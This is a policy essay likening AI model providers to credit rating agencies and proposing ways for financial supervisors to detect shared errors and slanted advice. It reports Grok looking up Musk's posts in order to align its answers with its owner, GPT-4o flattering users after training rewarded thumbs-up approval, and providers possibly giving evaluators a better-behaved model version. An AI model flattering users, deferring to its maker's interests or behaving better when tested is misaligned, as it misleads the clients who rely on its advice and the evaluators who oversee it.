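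Suppose an official asks the same three models how strong the case is for stricter rules on AI companies. If each model understates the case by six points, the average will also be six points too low. The companies' biases can offset each other where their interests conflict, but not where they share an interest.

A tilt that serves the provider's interest always goes in the same direction, so with the 200 lenders it would move the expected number of approvals away from 100 instead of making the total swing around 100.

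### Owners

Some of the clearest examples of an owner's views affecting a model come from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt, the text a company places ahead of every conversation, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Finke and Casper recount that xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, acknowledged the change and blamed an employee who had made it without asking. xAI reversed it.

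In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. Musk, who was born there, had promoted similar claims. xAI said someone had modified the system prompt without authorisation and bypassed its review process. It then started publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could check them.

In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked the newly released Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Before answering, Grok searched for Musk's posts on the subject. Nothing in the prompt told it to do this, so publishing the prompt would not have revealed the cause. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but it also had the information that it was Grok, made by xAI, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI then changed the prompt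 to require independent analysis.

If xAI's accounts are right, nobody with authority ordered what Grok did in these episodes. An employee's edit can affect every user within hours, and a model's answers can follow its owner's views without an instruction to do so. Credit rating agencies also had owners with interests, as ESMA's 2021 fine for Moody's showed. But a shareholder who wanted a better rating had to influence a committee, whose members could object or keep a record. People discovered the Grok episodes because the bot's replies were public or because a user could watch its searches. A bank that receives only the finished text of a credit memo would not see the model's searches or its replies to other users.

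### The user's approval

Users can also distort the answers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, endorsed poor ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI attributed the problem to how it scored answers during training, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. It had added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. Together with other changes, this weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check.

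A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A manager asks about a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 4 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. The table shows each reply's combined score under two sets of weights.

| Weight on quality and on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 50% and 50% | 6.0 | 7.5 |

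With the first set of weights, training favours candour. With the second it favours flattery, although nobody has decided that flattery is good.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its standard tests gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later called that the wrong decision.

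Paying for its own advice protects an institution least when the person whose plan the model judges also rates the answer. A manager who asks about a project they want approved is closer to an issuer than to an investor. They can reward a lenient answer directly with the thumbs-up button, without shopping around for a more lenient provider. An institution can partly correct for this by judging its AI tools on how their advice turned out rather than on how much staff liked them.

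### Governments as customers

Governments can influence models through what they buy. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires language models bought by federal agencies to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. To be neutral, a model must not have partisan judgements intentionally built into its output by the developer, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to write these conditions into contracts. A supplier that loses a contract for breaking them may have to pay the costs of removing the model.

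A government, like any client, has good reason to want answers without a hidden political slant. The order covers only what federal agencies buy, and suppliers can show compliance by disclosing documents such as system prompts and test results. Such disclosure would have exposed two of the three Grok episodes.

The objection is that the customer also decides what counts as neutral. The order's examples of bias are ideas opposed by the administration that issued it, such as diversity, equity and inclusion. A later administration could keep the wording and choose different examples. Companies also tend to sell much the same model to everyone, so a change made to keep a federal contract could affect the answers given to a council in another country that doesn't know about the order.

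For credit ratings, US law takes the opposite approach and bars the SEC from regulating their substance. People ask AI models many questions about the government, just as agencies rate it as a borrower, but the government also buys AI and can set conditions on the answers as a buyer.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about who controls how a model behaves and what the military may do with it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead of ending the relationship through ordinary purchasing procedures, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

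The Pentagon issued two designations under different laws, which led to two court cases, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). A federal judge in California blocked one designation on 26 March. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. The acting attorney general called that decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026).

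At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government should have tried something less drastic, such as not buying the model if it didn't meet the government's needs, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the supply chain risk designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

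The California court had reached a very different conclusion in August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process beforehand. The court thought officials' actions did not fit a real fear of sabotage, because they had considered declaring the company essential to national security, had kept negotiating a contract after the designation and were still discussing work on a new model. Because the cases concern different laws, one ruling does not cancel the other. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

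Even someone who thinks the Pentagon acted in bad faith can still accept part of the majority's reasoning, which is that a provider can change a model's behaviour by retraining it, rewriting its instructions or releasing a new version. This applies to OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic, and it matters to banks as well as armies. A rating agency could also change its methods, but it published each new grade, so clients knew when its opinion had changed.

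The dispute also creates pressure in the other direction. A provider that refuses a government's terms now risks losing other customers as well as the contract, because a designation can frighten them off. Before 2008, a few large banks could make a rating agency more lenient by threatening to leave. A government that can both buy a model and damage its maker's reputation has at least as much leverage, and a provider might give in without telling its other clients.

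### The organisations that test the models

The closest match to issuer-pays is among the organisations that evaluate AI models, not in the answers themselves. Clients use test results to choose a model, much as investors used ratings to choose a bond. Evaluators often depend on the company they assess, either for money or for early access to a model.

One well-documented case is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the work. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about OpenAI's role.

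Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding some solutions to check results independently.

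Epoch's later conduct counts in its favour, because it published a result that an evaluator wanting to please its funder could have withheld. When it tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it reported a score of about 10%, far below the figure OpenAI had announced. It noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power and a different selection of problems.

A mathematics test also leaves less room for leniency than a credit rating, because an answer is right or wrong. The funder could have influenced this test through who saw the problems in advance and what the public knew about the arrangement. Evaluators who decide whether a model is safe, or whether its advice is balanced, have to use far more judgment, so a funder's preferences could also affect their conclusions.

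An evaluator that refuses payment from AI companies can still depend on them in other ways. METR, an organisation that tests what advanced models can do, says that it does not take funding from AI companies, but it has used free access and computing credits from them. A company that dislikes a report can give the evaluator less time with the next model, or less information. It can also consult several evaluators and publicise the most favourable report, as issuers did when they shopped for ratings. This is one reason for proposals to have a public body license evaluators or assign them.

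## Oversight of AI suppliers that many institutions share

Financial regulators already supervise some of the technology companies that banks depend on. When many financial firms rely on a supplier, the EU and the UK can each designate it as a critical third party, which puts it under the direct oversight of financial authorities. By early December 2026, neither had designated a company that specialises in AI models. Both regimes also mainly aim to prevent outages, so designating OpenAI or Anthropic would not by itself lead anyone to check whether hundreds of banks are getting the same poor advice.

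### Which suppliers regulators oversee

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets rules for how financial firms manage their technology. It also lets the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities designate suppliers as critical. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), the criteria include a supplier's systemic importance, its role in essential financial activities and whether firms could find an alternative. A supplier with small contracts can therefore qualify if enough banks rely on it.

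In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate as critical third parties, usually after a recommendation from a financial regulator. The process takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The Treasury announced five more on 17 November, Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

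| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers designated | 19, in November 2025 | 9, in July and November 2026 |
| Examples | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, Orange | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, BlackRock, Bloomberg |
| Companies that specialise in AI models | None | None |
| Main powers | Demand information, inspect, make recommendations, impose penalties in some circumstances | Set and enforce rules, gather information, investigate |

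The EU examples come from National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*, and the description of the UK powers comes from HM Treasury (2024). Some risk managers doubt how much control the EU will have over American cloud companies, even though those companies' European subsidiaries are on its list (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*).

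Google and Microsoft also sell AI models, but their UK designation does not put the models' answers under review. UK oversight covers only the resilience of specific services, such as certain technology platforms. BlackRock, for example, once estimated losses on American insurers' mortgage securities. UK regulators will check whether its designated services keep running, but it is not their job to check whether its estimates are right.

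The EU may soon designate AI developers under DORA. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that such companies were likely to meet the criteria but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining.

A company might welcome designation, despite the inspections, because a bank's purchasing committee could take it as a sign of quality. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* stresses that designation is different from authorisation. SEC staff say much the same about registering a rating agency, but many investors relied on the registered agencies anyway.

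Suppliers already on the UK list have mostly supported the regime in public, though Bloomberg's European director said that "a coherent global approach will be key", a reasonable concern for a company that both the EU and the UK now oversee. The EU and the UK signed a cooperation agreement in January 2026. British regulators are also asking for views, until 19 January 2027, on how to recover the cost of this oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If the suppliers pay, the conflict of interest will be much weaker than under issuer-pays, because a supplier can't switch to a more lenient regulator.

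### Outages, shared errors and slanted advice

Regulators have good reason to worry about outages. Outside suppliers cause a third of technology failures at EU financial firms, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). In October 2026 the EU's banking regulator issued guidelines on what large banks should do when an important IT supplier fails (Hodge, 2026, *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms*).

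A model can run without interruption all year and still leave refinancing out of every council's budget options. Nobody would report this as an incident, because nothing would have stopped working.

Cecchetti and colleagues noted this gap in their December 2025 report for an advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system. DORA is meant to ensure resilience, they write, and does not cover systemic risks that the suppliers themselves create. They treat the use of similar models as a separate danger, because one flaw could make many institutions fail at once. Traditional stress tests capture this poorly because they measure how much banks owe one another, not which models they share.

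Their proposals include higher capital and liquidity requirements, extra capital for banks that use AI imprudently, and wider use of circuit breakers, which pause trading when a price moves too far. They also suggest labels on financial products that use AI, a financial stake in the outcome for AI providers, and a minimum "level of sophistication" for institutions that use AI. They would also give supervisors more staff and computing power, and ideally their own AI systems.

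Capital can absorb losses from a shared error, but a rule that sets each bank's capital separately will not require enough of it. Suppose ten banks each face a 10% chance that an AI error costs them $1 billion in a year. If the errors are independent, the chance that five or more banks suffer the loss in the same year is about 0.16%. If all ten use one model and its errors hit them together, the chance is 10%. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, so the rule would require the same capital. A supervisor could require more in the second case only if it knew which banks shared a model.

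Cecchetti and colleagues say that existing policy tools are probably sufficient once regulators recalibrate them, but elsewhere in the report they say that provider concentration and model uniformity "may require fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework". The second statement is more convincing for shared errors, because existing tools reveal little about them. The report's own executive summary began as a draft by Google's NotebookLM, which the researchers then edited extensively. An AI provider's product therefore made the first selection of what officials would read about the risks of AI providers.

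The ECB published its own paper on AI and financial stability on 18 November 2026. According to EconoTimes, the paper found that relying on the same few providers can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use AI for different tasks. A bank that uses a model to detect fraud and a fund that uses the same model to choose investments could therefore run into trouble at the same time. Institutions can also be exposed through the companies they lend to or invest in, if AI is changing those companies' businesses. The paper proposed collecting better data on how firms use AI, supervising the most important suppliers more closely and adapting the safeguards in financial markets.

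The ECB also recommended that financial firms identify where they depend on AI and cloud suppliers and plan fallbacks across several suppliers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. The table compares what the main measures would do about each kind of problem.

| Measure | Outages | Errors many clients share | Slanted advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation in the EU or UK | Main purpose | Little effect | Little effect |
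| Fallback suppliers | Helps | Helps only if the models err on different cases | Helps only if the suppliers' interests differ |
| More capital for banks | Absorbs some losses | Absorbs some losses | Absorbs some losses |
| Circuit breakers | Little effect | Slow a market's reaction | Little effect |
| "This product uses AI" labels | No effect | Little effect | Reveal the use of AI but not the slant |
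| A financial stake for providers | May help | May help if someone detects the error | May help if someone detects the slant |

In July 2026, Sheldon Mills of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, said the UK should review whether general-purpose models need regulating because they shape people's decisions about money (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*). The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* describes a consortium with industry that is studying concentration among model providers. Neither Mills's proposal nor the consortium has yet produced a rule about models' output.

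### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). European users lost access abruptly, so they had little chance to test a replacement first.

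There is little public information about how banks and other institutions coped. A client could have moved to an older Anthropic model, switched to another company's model, run an open-weight model on its own machines or done the work by hand. Using another model would have kept the work going but changed the advice. If, for example, a bank had reviewed 1,000 loan files in those 19 days and the replacement had flagged different risks in 12% of them, 120 borrowers would have faced different questions because of when they applied.

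When an adviser withdraws, the remaining advice can also become more concentrated. In the earlier example of 200 lenders, three advisers had 94, 40 and 16 clients, and the other 50 lenders had their own. The standard deviation of total approvals was 12.5. If the largest adviser withdraws and all 94 of its clients move to the second, the standard deviation rises to 15.2. If they split evenly between the other two, it rises only to 12.8. Fallback plans that all name the same replacement therefore give each lender a new adviser but make total approvals across the market more variable.

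Two suppliers in the same country can also fail for the same reason. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) reports that the US government had pushed back against models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. A bank that kept a contract with OpenAI in case it lost Anthropic would have been well protected against a technical failure, but less so against a US government order. In July the ESRB warned that having the leading AI companies outside the EU created "strategic dependency and geopolitical risks" and called for more European capacity. A strong European model would reduce that dependence, but if every European bank adopted it, they would all share its errors.

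### Fifty loan files and ten banks

A supervisor could look for shared errors without designating any AI company, because it can ask the banks it already supervises to take part in a test. Suppose it chooses 50 old loan files, each containing one serious risk that its specialists have agreed on, such as a guarantee that expires before the loan does. Ten banks run the files through their AI systems, using their usual software and instructions, and return the risk summaries. The specialists then record whether each summary mentions the risk.

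In this invented example, every system misses the risk in ten files. A bank that sees only its own result learns that its system catches 80% of serious risks, a rate that may be acceptable if staff review the summaries. The supervisor can also see which systems missed which files.

| Number of files | Systems that missed the risk | Total misses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All ten | 50 |
| 5 | Only the six systems built on model A | 30 |
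| 20 | One of the other four systems | 20 |
| 20 | None | 0 |

If each system missed 20% of files independently, on average fewer than two of the 50 files would be missed by five or more systems, and the chance that all ten would miss a given file would be about one in ten million. Here, ten files were each missed by at least six systems. The banks may not have known that six of them relied on model A, since some could have bought it inside another company's software.

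The pattern alone does not show why all ten systems missed the same five files. The files may simply be hard to assess. The supervisor could check by giving the files to experienced credit officers who work without AI. If the officers miss the risks too, buying different models or adding reviewers will not help much, and banks may need better information about borrowers.

A test of 50 files can reveal a large problem but is too small to measure it well. Five joint failures in 50 files is a rate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 22%. If all the systems failed together on only 2% of files, the test would have a 36% chance of including no such file. The result also applies only to loans like those in the test. If the specialists picked unusually difficult files, ordinary lending would have fewer errors.

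The supervisor would have to keep the files secret and replace them regularly, or vendors could tune their products to pass. It would also need people to mark the summaries, because a supervisor that used model A to check them might overlook the same expiring guarantees.

EU supervisors already do something similar with the internal models that banks use to calculate their capital. Banks apply those models to the same benchmark portfolios at least once a year, and the supervisors compare the results. Extending this to written advice would take more work, because people would have to read the summaries to count the errors.

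### A second supplier that errs differently

The results could help a bank choose a second supplier. In the example, a bank that uses model A misses ten risks. Adding another product built on model A doesn't reduce that number, but if the bank adds one of the four systems not built on model A and reads both summaries, it misses only the five risks that every system missed.

The bank has to pay for two systems and for staff to review the files on which they disagree. The two systems differ on ten of the 50 files, so a bank with 10,000 files a year would have about 2,000 to examine, plus any false alarms. That may be worthwhile for large loans but not for small ones. The second system also has to be accurate, because a poor one adds work and catches few errors.

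A bank can use a second AI supplier as a fallback during an outage or to catch its main model's errors, but the best model for one purpose is a poor choice for the other. A fallback should give nearly the same answers as the main model, so that the bank's lending doesn't change overnight. To catch errors, the bank needs a model that makes mistakes on different files from the main one. If regulators require "a second supplier" without saying which purpose it serves, banks will probably choose the model most similar to their main one, because it causes the least disruption.

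Banks could also satisfy such a rule by signing a contract they never use, or by buying two brands that run on the same model. If every bank chose as its second model the one that did best in the supervisor's test, they would all have the same pair. The EU's requirement for two ratings on structured securities has a similar weakness. It limits ratings shopping, but it would not have helped much against the assumption about house prices that all three large agencies shared.

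### Notice of changes and a public record

Suppose model A's developer releases an update, and each of the six banks that use it now misses eight files instead of ten. Each bank sees an improvement, but the old version handled four of those eight files correctly, so all six banks have started missing the same four additional files in one week. The supervisor can detect this only if it knows the date of the update and runs the same files on both versions.

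A notice rule could require providers to give each version a permanent name, announce changes in advance and keep the old version available for a while. Clients could then test the new version on their own past cases. Providers would have to run two versions at once, which uses expensive computing capacity, and a long notice period could delay urgent repairs. OpenAI began withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users after three days, and a rule that made it wait a month would not have helped clients. A sensible rule would let a provider return to an earlier version immediately and explain afterwards.

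Providers could avoid the rule by calling a change minor. They could also change the hidden instructions that come before each conversation instead of the model itself, or send some questions to a cheaper model. So the rule would have to cover anything that materially changes the answers. Software vendors would need to pass the notice on to banks, since many banks have no contract with the model's developer.

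A public record would show how each version of a model did on a fixed set of questions. It would be less informative than the rating histories that agencies must publish, because a developer can prepare for known questions in a way that an agency can't prepare for a default. Keeping some questions secret would help. The developer should also publish old failures that remain unfixed. When S&P adopted a stricter mortgage model in 2006, investors could not see which existing ratings would have failed it.

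### Sales staff and commercial ties

The SEC's separation rule keeps sales staff out of rating decisions, and a similar rule could apply to AI providers. Employees who sell advertising, cloud services or large contracts would have no say over training or hidden instructions that affect advice on those subjects. The provider would also disclose its relevant investments and partnerships.

The rule would have smaller drawbacks than most of the others, although sales staff are often the first to hear what clients dislike about a model, and some of those complaints are useful. A provider could comply fully and still produce slanted advice. Without involving any sales staff, it could reward a model for answers that users approve of or for recommendations that lead to a purchase. Gemini's tendency to favor Google's services may also have come from its training data, without anyone deciding on it.

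Disclosure has limits too. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest labelling funds whose managers use AI. A customer would learn something from such a label about how the fund works, but little about whom the advice favours. The "Sponsored" labels and warning in the book-choosing experiment made no clear difference to what people chose.

Testing the advice itself would be better. The supervisor could prepare ten of its loan files in two versions, identical except that the borrower buys cloud services from the model's maker in one and from a rival in the other. An unbiased model, equally likely to rate either version higher, would favour its maker's customer in eight or more of the ten pairs only about 5% of the time. Ten pairs would catch a strong bias but miss a mild one, so a regulator would need many more before relying on a result that showed no bias.

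### The client's own judgement

Both the EU and the UK leave financial firms responsible for the risks of using a supplier, even a designated one. Firms therefore have a reason to check the AI they buy, but many lack the knowledge to do so. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they built (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). For bought systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts.

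Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. The total number of highly material systems also grew, so the number from outside suppliers must have risen by more than half among the firms that replied. The most common governance difficulty, cited by 54% of respondents, was applying the usual rules for checking models to a vendor's product.

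The British technology trade body techUK argues that financial firms "don't need to own the tech stack to be sovereign", and that capability, control and choice matter more. That is a fair objection to demands that every country or bank build its own models. But a firm that relies on its vendor's assurances has limited control, and a choice of vendors is of little use if the firm can't tell whether their models differ.

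The OCC's rule requiring American banks to judge for themselves ended automatic reliance on ratings, but it burdened small banks disproportionately, and any bank could use someone else's reasoning to document its judgments. AI makes such evasion much easier because a model can write the recommendation, the independent review and the explanation of why the reviewer agreed.

A narrower duty would be harder to fake. For its largest loans, a bank could have an officer list the main risks before opening the AI summary, and keep both the officer's list and the summary. An examiner could then see how often the officer found a risk the model had missed. If that never happened in 500 files, either the model was excellent or the officers had copied its answers. The examiner could find out which by giving the officers a few files in which the AI summary leaves out a known risk.

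The "level of sophistication" that Cecchetti and colleagues propose could backfire, because small banks that could not meet it might all hire the same consultant to certify them. Those banks would then use the same method of checking AI, as well as the same AI.

### Liability

An AI provider that has to pay for the damage its advice causes has a reason to look for errors before clients do, which is the argument for requiring providers to have skin in the game. Cecchetti and colleagues say this requirement would first need very clear legal responsibility for harm that AI causes. At present, a bank's loss might involve the company that trained the model, a vendor that wrote the hidden instructions, and an employee who accepted the answer.

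A shared error may also cause a large total loss that consists of many losses too small to justify separate lawsuits. Suppose an omission costs 200 banks $5 million each, or $1 billion in all. If a lawsuit costs a bank $2 million and has a 30% chance of success, the bank would recover only $1.5 million on average, so it has no reason to sue. If no bank sues, the provider pays nothing. A joint lawsuit that cost $20 million and had the same chance of success would recover $300 million on average, so a liability law for AI advice would need to let clients combine their claims.

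Providers could respond by excluding financial advice in their terms of service, much as the rating agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings when Congress made the agencies liable as experts. Banks might keep using the models with less protection than before. A provider could also add so many warnings to every answer that nobody would read them. Or it could buy insurance, which would compensate clients but weaken its incentive to be careful. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that insurers could accumulate large, concentrated exposures to AI failures. An insurer that covered 200 clients of one model would face all their claims at once if the model failed.

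The Bathurst case, which was decided on whether a reasonably competent agency could have given the rating, is a more promising precedent. A court could apply a similar test to a provider that knew about a serious omission and did not fix it. The test would work best alongside notice and testing, because a supervisor's report would show what the provider knew and when. It would do little about errors that nobody had found or that every competent provider would have made.

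### Who chooses the evaluator

AI companies can often decide who tests their models and how much access the testers get. A public body could license evaluators, so that only qualified organisations could issue recognised reports. With licensing alone, a company could still hire three honest evaluators and publish the most favourable report. In the earlier ratings example, selecting the most favourable result raised the average published score from 70 to 77.5. The public body could prevent this by also assigning evaluators, so that the company would pay for a test but could not choose who ran it. In the example, random assignment brought the average back to 70.

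Assignment has never had a proper trial in credit ratings, because the SEC never created the board that the Senate voted for. The same problems of weak incentives and implied official approval would arise with AI. But accuracy should be easier to reward in AI testing. A rating agency's mistake may take years to appear, whereas a public body can give several evaluators a model with known faults and see within weeks which evaluators find them.

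Licensing can also protect existing licence holders, as SEC registration may have done for the large rating agencies. A public body could avoid this by licensing evaluators mainly on how many planted faults they find, but it would need enough technical staff to set those tests. Cecchetti and colleagues describe supervisors as in an "arms race" with the private sector, and a body that fell behind might rely on the AI companies to explain what to look for.

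A company could still cooperate selectively, by giving the evaluator less time or supplying a version that behaves better than the one clients use. Evaluators could guard against this by repeating part of the test through an ordinary bank's account with the company, without telling the company which questions were theirs.
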